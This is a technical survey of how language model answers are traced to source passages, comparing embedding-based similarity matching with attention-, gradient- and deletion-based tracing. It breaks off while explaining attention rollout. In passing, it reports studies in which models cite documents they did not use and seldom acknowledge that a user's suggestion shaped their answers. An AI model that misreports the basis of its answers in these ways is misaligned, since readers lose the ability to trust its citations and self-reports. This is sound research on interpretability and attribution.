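# Similarity-based attribution and activation-based tracing of language model answers

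## What it means for a passage to be the source of an answer

Source attribution is the task of identifying the text that a language model's answer came from. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many products now give the model documents along with the user's question so that the answer can include citations. One family of methods, similarity matching, compares the text of the finished answer with the text of each passage (a sentence, chunk or document that could be the source). Another family, activation tracing, uses measurements from inside the model to find the passages it used to compute the answer. Both identify a passage as the source, but "source" can refer to two different relations between a passage and an answer.

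A passage can support an answer without being its source. Suppose a user gives a model the passage "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and asks for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin". The passage supports the answer, but the model would very probably have answered "Berlin" without it, because its training text named the German capital many times. The model may have used the passage or answered from memory, and the output is the same either way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this case and adds a second document, about Berlin's nightlife. A model that already has its answer and only looks for a matching word might cite that document too, although it contains nothing about capitals.

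### How a passage reaches the answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a finished answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question and the system adds them to the model's input, called the context. To the model, a retrieved passage is just a run of earlier tokens. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state without any document, because training stored it in the model's parameters. The context can conflict with this knowledge. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave two older model families, Pythia and GPT-2, sentences such as "The capital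 of Poland is London" and measured how often the models then answered "London" instead of "Warsaw". The results depended heavily on how often the country and the false city had appeared in the training text, so the context does not always override parametric knowledge.

Nearly all current models are transformers of one type, the decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names it as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude (though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its GPT-4 and GPT-5 models). Such a model consists of a stack of layers. For each token it holds a vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to that vector. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

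$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ comes from the attention part of the layer and $f_i^l$ from a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so whatever a passage in the context contributes to the answer has to pass through attention.

Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head turns the hidden state of the current token $t$ into a query $q_t$, and the hidden state of each token $i$ up to and including $t$ into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Leaving out normalization and word position, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) does, the head's output is

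$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i\Big) W_O, \qquad \alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $K$ collects the keys, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a key and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. The numbers $\alpha_{t,i}$ are the attention weights. They are positive and add up to one, so each is the share that this head gives to token $i$. A weight fixes how much of $v_i$ enters the sum. It carries no information about what $v_i$ contains, or about whether any later layer makes use of it. There are also a great many weights. As the notation in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) makes plain, every head in every layer has its own matrix of them, with a row and a column for each token, so "the attention on a passage" is a single number only after somebody has chosen which heads to count and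 how to average them.

Later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, so a passage's keys and values stay fixed while the answer grows. Systems store them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step. When the question follows the passage, the question's tokens attend to the passage before the answer begins, so their cache entries may already contain part of the passage's content. A method that measures a passage's contribution only by the attention on its own tokens will miss that part.

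The last term is the gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes when an input number changes slightly. The gradient at a passage token is large if a small change to the token's vector would change the probability of the answer a lot. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on these methods, warns that no such score, however high, proves that the token was necessary. The notes recommend intervening, for instance by changing "France" to "Italy" in the input and checking that the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

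### Support and causal contribution

Two research communities had used the word "attribution" for years with different meanings. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave each meaning its own name. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the output, and contributive attribution finds a source that influenced the model to produce it. The ambiguity remains in later work. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) defines attribution as presenting a passage that supports the correctness of an answer, without requiring that the passage influenced the model.

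Worledge and colleagues define both through an evaluator, a function that scores a source $s$ against a span $z$ of the answer. For support, the score is 1 if $s$ corroborates $z$ and 0 otherwise. They list three readings of "corroborates": the span occurs word for word in the source, paraphrases something there, or follows logically from it. The choice of reading matters even for the single word "Berlin". The night-life document contains the word and so passes the word-for-word test, but only the first document implies that Berlin is the capital.

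A passage that supports an answer would still support it if a different model, or a person, had written the same answer. Similarity matching can therefore work without access to the model that wrote the answer, but this is also a reason to doubt that similarity alone could establish anything about what caused the answer.

Causal contribution is always relative to a particular model, and it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Worledge and colleagues define it first for a training document $s$, by considering how the model would behave on the same output if it had trained on everything except $s$. They offer two ways to score the difference. One uses the model's loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the output. The other is based on whether the meaning of the output changes. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. By the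 second method, a training document contributes if the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if it would have answered "3,475,000 meters".

For passages in the context nobody has to retrain anything. An appendix to the same paper proposes the alternative comparison, with the passage missing from the input, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a method on it. With context $C$, question $Q$ and answer $R$, the simplest measure of what passage $s$ contributed is

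$$\Delta(s) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s,\, Q).$$

Two invented examples show the scale of $\Delta$. If "Berlin" has probability 0.99 with the passage and 0.97 without it, $\Delta$ is about 0.02. If the passage reports something that happened after the model's training ended, and removing it lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.01, $\Delta$ is about 4.6.

A passage can support an answer without causing it, as when a model answers "Berlin" from memory and the passage gives the same answer. The reverse is also possible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, since no passage states the false claim, but a search for causes should find the sentence that the model misread.

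The Berlin case shows a problem with measuring cause by removal. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a passage can score near zero either because it is irrelevant or because it states something the model already knows. Their example is a page of software documentation that correctly states that a certain command works in one version of a library. A user needs the page to check the answer, but removing it changes almost nothing.

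Changing the passage is a different experiment from removing it. Suppose the passage is edited to read "The capital of Germany is Hamburg". If the model now answers "Hamburg", the passage was determining the answer, even though the model would still have answered "Berlin" without it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this kind of test at scale by replacing dates and other numbers in retrieved passages with false ones. One model of about 7 billion parameters could produce the original value without any context for 220 claims, but it reported the false value from the edited passage for 191 of them. So a model can know a fact and still take its answer from the passage, which means that testing what it knows does not establish what it used. Editing can also miss a passage's influence because, as Abbas and colleagues concede, a model might normally use a passage but resist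 it once it contains an error. Causal contribution is therefore best understood as covering both comparisons, meaning that the answer would have been less likely if the passage had been absent or different. It is useful to check which of the two an experiment tested.

### Faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues combine support and cause in their definition of a faithful citation. A citation of document $a$ for statement $s$ is faithful if

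- $a$ was among the documents that the model had retrieved as context,
- $a$ supports $s$, and
- $a$ causally affected $s$.

A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for cases where the model produces an answer from memory and then looks for a document that agrees with it. They tested for it by planting statements in passages that gave no real grounds for citing them. They admit that the definition is somewhat abstract and that no single test is enough to establish the third condition. The definition also sets no threshold. In the invented Berlin numbers above, the passage raised the probability of the answer from 0.97 to 0.99, and whoever applies the definition must decide whether that counts as "causally affected".

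Abbas and colleagues used their edited passages to measure how often the third condition fails. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model kept the original value although the passages now gave another. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models of the six, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so these figures may not hold for the systems most people use.

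Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out whether its answer depended on a passage. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports a study in which users included a suggested answer in their question. When the suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged this only 1–31% of the time. The paper observes that users can already see whether an answer agrees with the suggestion, so an attribution is useful only if it also shows whether the answer depended on it. The same applies to passages.

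### What a method inspects and what it claims

Attribution methods differ in what they inspect, which can be text or the inside of the model, and in what they claim, which can be that a source supports an answer or that it caused the answer. All four combinations exist. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) come close to treating these two distinctions as one. They say that checks on the finished text answer "Could this source support the claim?" but leave open whether the source caused the claim, and they conclude that assessing faithfulness requires a look inside the model. They are right about the limits of checking the finished text. Their conclusion holds for a single run, where the output alone cannot reveal the cause, but an experimenter can also test for causes without looking inside the model, by running it again with a different input.

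| | Measures support or likeness | Measures causal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks only at text and output probabilities** | Compare the answer with each passage | Delete or edit a passage and run the model again |
| **Looks at internal states** | Compare the hidden states of the answer with those of each passage | Copy an internal state from one run into another and see what changes |

Comparing hidden states is the combination most likely to mislead. It measures only similarity, but it looks like a trace of the computation because it needs full access to the model and uses the model's own vectors. The vector for "Berlin" in the answer may lie close to the vector for "Berlin" in the passage because both stand for the same city in similar sentences, even if the passage's vector had no effect on the answer's.

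ContextCite, a deletion method, measures the effect of passages on an answer without reading attention weights or hidden states. It needs only the probability that the model assigns to its answer when different passages are removed. Current papers group such methods with ones that do read the model's internals. In its survey of earlier work, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists deletion methods and gradient methods together under the heading of context attribution.

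Internal quantities can support causal claims when an experiment backs them. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) used causal mediation analysis, which intervenes on parts of the model, to find the components that matter when a model answers from a document. These included a small set of attention heads that reliably indicated the source. Without such an experiment, an attention weight or gradient read from a single run is better treated as a clue about cause than as a measurement of it.

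Outside tests can miss a change in how a model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues note that when someone alters a cited passage, a model that had relied on it may fall back on other evidence or on memory and write the same sentence as before. Van Dort and Heuss have a point about such cases.

### Who needs which

Someone checking a fact needs a source that supports it. If a reliable passage states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the reader can believe the model's answer regardless of how the model produced it. Worledge and colleagues therefore list question answering and fact checking as uses that need only corroborative attribution, and one or two good sources are usually enough.

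Model auditors ask about cause, as do publishers who want payment for work that shaped an output and regulators who want to know whether a person's deleted data still has an effect. For these uses, Worledge and colleagues ask for contributive attribution with high recall, meaning it finds all the sources that mattered, because missing a major contributor could have legal consequences.

Some jobs require evidence of both support and cause. To show that a model has memorized a document, an auditor has to find that the output matches the text exactly and that the document strongly influenced the output. A lawyer reviewing a rental contract drafted by a model wants to know that its terms comply with local law, which is a question of support, and that they did not come from contracts written for another state, which is a question of cause.

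Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage does not confirm a claim it did not produce, even if the two agree, which would give readers who are checking facts a reason to care about cause as well. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a good atlas confirms that Berlin is the capital whether or not the model used it. The worry is more serious when the documents disagree with one another. A model that answers from memory and then cites whichever passage agrees will always appear to have evidence for its answer, and a reader who follows the citation will not see the passage that contradicts it. The worry also applies when readers cannot judge the passage, as with a technical paper on drug interactions, and take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that this matters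 in practice. Its classifiers use hidden states to detect whether an answer rests on the context or on prior knowledge, and mismatches between the two raised the risk of an error by 30–70%, most of all when the context was misleading. Even so, answers with the right attribution were sometimes wrong, so a reader who learns that the model used the passage still has to check what the passage says.

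## Matching a finished answer to passages by similarity

Similarity matching starts once the answer is complete and needs only text. A program splits the answer and the source documents into chunks, such as sentences, paragraphs or runs of a fixed number of tokens. It turns each chunk into a list of numbers, compares every answer chunk with every source chunk, ranks the source chunks by how similar the numbers are, and cites the top one. Many programs cite nothing that scores below a set threshold.

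The numbers come from an embedding model, usually a separate transformer that its developers trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. Many of these models compute a vector for each token and average them into one vector for the whole chunk, its embedding. To compare the embedding $a$ of an answer chunk with the embedding $p$ of a passage, most programs use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

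$$\cos(a,p)=\frac{a\cdot p}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the answer is $(1,2,2)$, passage A is $(2,1,2)$ and passage B is $(2,-2,1)$. The squares in each vector add up to 9, so each has length 3. For A, the products add up to $2+2+4=8$, so the cosine is $8/(3 \times 3) = 8/9$, or about 0.89. For B, they add up to $2-4+2=0$, so the cosine is 0 and the program ranks A first. The score depends only on direction, so doubling every number in A would leave its score at 0.89.

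Whether the program then cites A depends on the threshold, which has no natural value. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, looked up the default thresholds in two widely used toolkits for building on language models. A LlamaIndex component that judges whether an answer is correct uses 0.8, and a LangChain component that removes redundant documents uses 0.95. Passage A would pass only the first. These components do different jobs, but Frias also found that the best threshold for a single job moved by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the two texts shared.

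### Other ways to compare the texts

The simplest alternative to embeddings is to count shared words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that occur in either. "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and "Germany has its capital in Berlin" share three of nine words, for a score of 0.33. "The capital of Germany is not Berlin" contradicts the first sentence but shares six of seven words with it, for a score of 0.86.

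BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, refines the count. For an answer $a$ and a passage $p$ it adds up a score for each word $w$ of the answer:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(a,p)=\sum_{w\in a}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}.$$

Here $f(w,p)$ is how often the word occurs in the passage, $|p|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average length of all passages, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the user chooses. The factor $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is large for words that few passages contain, so "Berlin" counts for much more than "the". Each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before. For example, with $k_1=1.2$ and a passage of average length, a word that occurs twice scores 1.375 times as much as a word that occurs once. BM25 works well for names and technical terms, but it gives no credit for synonyms.

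An entailment classifier, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, estimates the probability that one text implies another. This comes closer to support than cosine similarity does, partly because implication has a direction. "The capital of Germany is Berlin" implies that Berlin is in Germany, but not the other way round, while the cosine of two embeddings is the same in either order. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, finds the best passage for each sentence $r_j$ of an answer and then scores the answer by its weakest sentence:

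$$\min_j\;\max_p\;P(p \text{ entails } r_j).$$

The most flexible variant uses a language model to judge which candidate passages support the answer. The model can combine two passages or resolve a pronoun, but it takes more compute per answer than cosine similarity and can make its own mistakes.

Papers often call all of these "post-hoc" attribution. The term is ambiguous because *C²-Cite* (2026) uses it for methods that read hidden states or attention after the answer is finished.

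### Answering first and finding sources afterwards

In the purest use of similarity matching, the model answers without any documents, and a search component then looks for passages that agree with the answer. The literature calls this generate-then-retrieve. RARR (2022) was an early and influential example. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), RARR takes an answer a model wrote from parametric knowledge, retrieves evidence for it, and revises the answer in a single step to agree with that evidence. A successor, ARE, breaks a long answer into single facts and searches for each separately.

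A passage retrieved in this way cannot have caused the original draft, because the model had not seen it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call such citations unfaithful to the model by design. RARR is a partial exception, because evidence that prompts a revision does cause the revised words. Wallat and colleagues apply the same label to systems that give the model documents first and run a new search for citations afterwards. The label is too strong for these systems if it means that the citation must be wrong about the cause. The second search may well find a passage that the model used, but the match does not show whether the model used it.

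*MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for company archives of more than 500,000 documents. The system retrieves passages, has OpenAI's gpt-5.4 write an answer from them, and then calls the same model again to pick out the documents that directly support the finished answer. The second call reduced the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers. The paper calls the discarded documents "unsupported or unused". The second call receives only the answer and the retrieved text, so it can judge whether a document supports the answer, but it has no evidence of whether the first call used that document.

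Components that need less computation are also still common. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) built a generate-then-retrieve baseline that splits the answer and the documents into sentences and matches them with BM25 and a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They also used word overlap to repair quotations. When a model copied a supporting sentence slightly wrong, their program replaced it with the most similar text from the cited document, using a Jaccard score of 0.7. On the question set ASQA, the accuracy of one model's quoted evidence was 61.87 out of 100, up from 12.80 when the model was only asked to quote. Word overlap suits this task because the quotation is meant to copy a particular sentence.

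### What the match takes for granted

Four assumptions turn a high similarity score into a claim about a source, and each can fail separately.

To begin with, likeness has to indicate origin. The method measures how closely two texts agree, and agreement has many causes, including a model that answers from memory and happens to match a passage. Even as a guide to the right evidence, likeness is imperfect. Yeginbergen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each claim and its citation as well as the accuracy of the cited evidence. On ASQA, their generate-then-retrieve baseline had the most accurate evidence, at 75.07, and the lowest similarity, at 42.93. A system that made a model quote evidence as it wrote had a similarity of 72.16 but an accuracy of only 29.99. (A language model had marked the correct evidence for this set, and the researchers then reviewed it by hand.)

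The true source also has to be among the candidates. Some passage always ranks first, even if the relevant document is missing from the archive or the answer came from training. A similarity threshold is supposed to catch these cases, but it works only if true sources reliably score higher than the best wrong passage.

Each chunk has to make sense on its own. The sentence "He became emperor in 1804" refers to Napoleon only because earlier sentences name him, so an embedding computed from that sentence alone doesn't represent Napoleon.

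Finally, the embedding model has to measure the kind of similarity that matters for the task. Embedding models learn from examples of texts that belong together, usually because they share a topic. But someone checking a drug dose cares about a one-digit difference between two sentences on the same topic.

### Negation, numbers and names

Negation is the best-known weakness of similarity matching. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested a long sentence about funding that "may be available" for a grant programme. The cosine between this sentence and a version with "may very well be available" was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of the two was negated. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) shows the same pattern in medical phrases. Three embedding models scored "No evidence of tumour" against "Evidence of tumour" at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96.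 The third model gave a lower score, 0.92, to "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same thing.

Frias tested the effect of this in a working system that used a cosine threshold of 0.60 to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. The system missed all 56 changes Frias tried. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the pair scored 0.9608. A program that matched by similarity alone could easily cite a passage that said "administer" as the source of an answer that said "withhold".

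Frias gives a good reason to think that embeddings may represent negation at least partly. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they restate it, so comparing natural reversals with natural restatements mostly measures wording. Frias therefore built reversal and paraphrase pairs with the same proportion of shared words. On these pairs, the two best of nine embedding configurations distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen pair of one kind above a randomly chosen pair of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The configuration used in the working system stayed near chance. The test had only ten pairs per condition, all from one project, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the argument about wording does not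 depend on them.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *ALEE*. They changed one element of meaning in English sentences and checked whether an embedding model placed a translation of each original closer to the original than to the altered version. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Models did worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced a word with a more general one. These results are compatible with cosines of 0.96 for negated pairs, because the ranking is still correct if the true match scores higher, even at 0.97. High scores for contradictions are a much bigger problem for a threshold than for a ranking. In Frias's tests, no configuration exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.70 (guessing gives 0.5) at any of five thresholds found in real software.

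The results are worse for numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing numbers, the right answer scored higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older encoder models 51%. But this test is harder than most source attribution because the embedding must reflect that 20 is more than 15. In source attribution, an answer that reports a 20% stake will often repeat the "20%" from its source, which BM25 can match exactly.

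*Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a search for "3 fairy tales" may give too low a score to a text about "5 fairy tales", although the subject is the same. The paper attributes this to the model treating numbers as ordinary tokens rather than as quantities. So a wrong figure may lower a passage's score too little or too much, and users cannot easily predict which.

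*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports that embeddings also make it hard to distinguish entities with similar names from entities that are the same. The paper instead embedded only the subject and relation of each fact and compared those with cosine similarity, which separated exact matches from near ones more clearly. A citation system could try the same with short factual claims, but it would first have to extract a subject and a relation from every sentence.

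Training can reduce some of these errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned an embedding model on artificial examples of negation and hedging. The model improved considerably on negation tests and did about as well as before on general ones. Such gains may not carry over to other texts. In Frias's tests, which did not include that model, a rule combining cosine with word overlap scored 0.750 on the texts he had designed it around and 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session.

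The evidence that replacing cosine with an entailment classifier helps is mixed. In Frias's tests, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of texts and 0.533 on the second. Sinha tested whether the best-passage score could separate supported answers from unsupported ones, using a threshold set to catch about 95% of the unsupported answers. His method combined cosine, entailment and a token-level score. It wrongly flagged no supported answers when the unsupported ones were swapped in from other questions. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written plausible errors, it wrongly flagged every supported answer, as did cosine and entailment when each was used alone.

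Sinha's entailment classifier did better when paired with a second one, but the pair still wrongly flagged 57% of the supported answers. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the answers directly, wrongly flagged 7% but caught only 67% of the unsupported ones. When Sinha loosened the embedding threshold until it also caught about 67%, it still flagged about 78% of the supported answers. These percentages may not transfer, because the answers came from models that are now old and the work is one researcher's. A model that processes the passage and the answer together will probably detect errors that a comparison of two vectors misses.

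### The forehead injury

A chunk can lose its meaning when it stands alone. *Attention-based attribution* (O'Neill, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, published in October 2025 by Baseten, a company that hosts and fine-tunes language models for other firms. The researchers had a model write a clinical note from the transcript of a medical visit, and the note listed an ankle abrasion, a wrist laceration and a forehead contusion. They split the text at line breaks and full stops, embedded each chunk and looked at the three source chunks with the highest cosine similarity to the list. The source for the forehead contusion was not among them. The transcript has the question "And the forehead injury?" on one line and the answer "It's a bump with a small cut" on a later one. The answer does not contain the word "forehead", so its embedding was not very similar to that of the phrase in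 the note.

Baseten's attribution system, which reads attention weights, did find the line. However, Baseten sells this rival method, and the test is one synthetic case that O'Neill and colleagues themselves call contrived. They also do not say which embedding model they used. Their explanation is still convincing, and BM25 would probably have failed too, because "bump with a small cut" has no words in common with "forehead contusion".

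It is less clear how much the example shows about similarity matching in general, because their program cut the transcript between a question and its reply. A program that kept the two together would have had "forehead" and "bump" in the same chunk. But the longer a chunk is, the less any one detail affects its embedding. Michail and colleagues found that embedding models were 15% to 16% less accurate on paragraphs than on single sentences when only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

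### Embedding a chunk with its surroundings

O'Neill and colleagues write that a chunk's embedding can contain only information from the chunk itself. This is true when a program embeds each chunk separately, but two established methods let the embedding include information from outside the chunk.

Late chunking puts the whole document through the embedding model before splitting it. In the notation of *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025), the model reads chunks $c_1,\dots,c_N$ as one text and produces a vector $h_t$ for every token. The embedding of a chunk is then the average over its own tokens:

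$$\phi_{\mathrm{LC}}(c_i)=\frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{t\in c_i}h_t.$$

Because the model's attention has already mixed information between tokens, the vectors for "It's a bump" can reflect the earlier question about the forehead. The other way, contextual retrieval, adds a short introduction to each chunk and embeds the two together. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on searching legal texts, explains that a language model receives the document and one chunk and writes the introduction, typically in 50 to 100 tokens. For "It's a bump", the introduction could mention the patient's forehead.

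*Context is Gold* tested late chunking and contextual retrieval on questions that a chunk alone often cannot answer. For one set, about football, a language model had removed explicit mentions of the subject from every chunk except the first in each document. On a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the right chunk near the top, ordinary embeddings scored 19.1 on this set and late chunking scored 54.6. Averaged over all eight sets, ordinary embeddings scored 52.0, late chunking 61.0 and contextual retrieval 72.4. These are large gains on a problem very like the missing forehead example, though the benchmark's designers chose tasks where context ought to help. On Covid-QA, where questions often share technical terms with the right chunk, late chunking lowered the score from 61.7 to 40.0.

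That drop matters for citations. Context can help a program find the right document among many but make it harder to find the right line within it. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two tasks separately with four embedding models and six ways of splitting text. In searches across a collection, late chunking raised each model's average score by 2.8% to 6.4%. Much of this gain came from texts that a language model had split into single facts, which lose the most context when they stand alone.

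For searches within one book, each model's average score fell by 3.8% to 53.2%. Scores fell in 21 of the 24 configurations in Zhou and colleagues' table, although they write that scores fell in every one. They suspect that the embeddings take on the themes of the whole document, so chunks from the same book come to resemble one another.

The clinical note example involves searching within one document. Late chunking might add the forehead to the line about the bump, but it might also add the ankle and the wrist. A transcript is also much shorter than a novel, and none of these studies used finished answers as the search text, so they can't establish how the example would turn out. Further training may help. *Context is Gold* trained a model to treat other chunks of the same document as wrong matches, so that each chunk had to stay distinct from its neighbours. The average score rose to 75.6.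 The Covid-QA score recovered to 56.0, still below the score for separate chunks.

Contextual retrieval looks like the better fix here, because it supplies the missing word and barely reduced performance on Covid-QA, where it scored 60.7. It takes about 1.9 seconds to process a document, compared with 0.016 seconds for late chunking, but the difference hardly matters for a single transcript. The match also depends on how another model interprets the document. If that model links the bump to the wrong injury, the program will produce a wrong citation with a high score.

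The forehead example is good evidence against embedding isolated lines, but weak evidence against similarity matching in general. Even with better embeddings, a match wouldn't show whether the model had used the line when it wrote the note.

### Why people use it anyway

Similarity matching works with any model, including those that return nothing but text through a commercial service. It can also run long after the answer was written, on text from an unknown model or from a person. O'Neill and colleagues, who object to calling the result attribution, accept that a company with access only to text has little else to work with. (It can also rerun the model with passages deleted, at the price of many more calls.)

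Similarity matching also takes little computation, because a program embeds each passage once, reuses the vector for every later answer, and can compare vectors with very little work. Sinha reports spending less than a dollar on computing for his experiments. Asking a language model to find the evidence takes more computation, but a system can limit this by giving the model only the few candidates that less intensive matching has ranked highest.

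The method gives readers a passage they can compare with the answer to check a claim. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. On ALCE, a set of general questions, the more elaborate method of citing afterwards found 75% of the correct citations, while its counterpart that cited during writing found 37%. Human evaluators found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations added during writing. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, citing during writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the correct citations (27% against 74%).

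Saxena and colleagues' comparison is not a clean test of similarity, because some of the methods they classify as adding citations after the answer is written have a model write the citation instead of matching texts. Evaluators judged that 37% of the responses with later citations contained a source that was invented or came from outside the reference collection. A program that can choose only from a fixed set of passages cannot invent a source, though it can choose the wrong one.

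## Tracing an answer through attention, hidden states and gradients

Activation tracing usually starts from attention weights, hidden states or gradients. Turning any of them into one score per passage involves choices that can change the result.

### Adding up attention

An answer of a few hundred tokens can come with billions of attention weights. To reduce them to one score per passage, a program adds up the weights on the passage's tokens and averages the result over the answer tokens and over a chosen set of heads. Let $z$ be the part of the answer in question, $H$ the chosen heads from any layers, and $\alpha^{h}_{t,i}$ the weight that head $h$ gives to token $i$ when the model processes token $t$. The score of passage $s$ is

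$$S(s)=\frac{1}{|z|\,|H|}\sum_{t\in z}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{i\in s}\alpha^{h}_{t,i}.$$

The model predicts each token at the position before it, so the attention weights that helped produce "Berlin" belong to the token just before "Berlin", and a program that traces the answer needs to shift the positions by one. Long passages also have an advantage because their weight is summed over more tokens. Dividing by the passage's length removes this advantage but dilutes the weight on a single decisive word in a long passage.

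Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. A head's weights always add up to one, so some tokens must receive weight even when no earlier token is relevant. O'Neill and colleagues report that sinks are typically punctuation marks, articles and tokens that mark structure. The invented numbers below show how a sink affects the scores of two passages.

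| | Sink | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 1** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Head 2** | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| **Average** | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.275 |

The sink has the highest weight in every row, so a program that included it might report a comma as the main source. Without the sink, B has more than twice the weight of A on average, but in head 1 alone, A has twice the weight of B. This difference comes only from the choice of heads, since the model, text and answer are the same.

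The result can also depend on how a program removes the sink. It might rescale each head's remaining weights to add up to one before averaging, which narrows B's lead here to 0.62 against 0.38. Rescaling makes a head with nearly all its weight on the sink count as much as any other head, which can change the winner. If head 1 gave 0.90 to the sink, 0.09 to A and 0.01 to B, and head 2 gave 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, B would win on the plain average, but A would win after rescaling.

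To find sinks, O'Neill and colleagues take the logarithm of the median weight that each input token receives across the answer. A token counts as a sink if this value is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Using the median keeps a token that matters for only one phrase from being counted as a sink. However, a token that matters for every word of a short answer could also have a high median, and the rule would then discard relevant evidence.

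There is no agreed way to choose the heads. O'Neill and colleagues explain that early layers tend to track grammar and later ones meaning, so averaging all the heads mixes different kinds of attention. AT2 uses deletion experiments to learn a weight for each head. Even a head that reliably finds possible answers may attend to ones that the model doesn't use.

The attention weights also leave out the length of the value vectors they multiply. Suppose in head 2 the value vector for B has length 0.1 and the one for A has length 2. Then B adds a vector of length $0.45\times0.1=0.045$ to the head's output, while A adds one of length $0.05\times2=0.1$, even though B gets nine times as much attention.

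### Attention rollout

Measuring attention on a passage's tokens misses information from the passage that reaches the answer through the question's tokens. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to follow such indirect paths.

Rollout first averages the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $W_l$, in which each row contains the weights that one token gives to the others. Because each layer adds to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it, rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the layers together:

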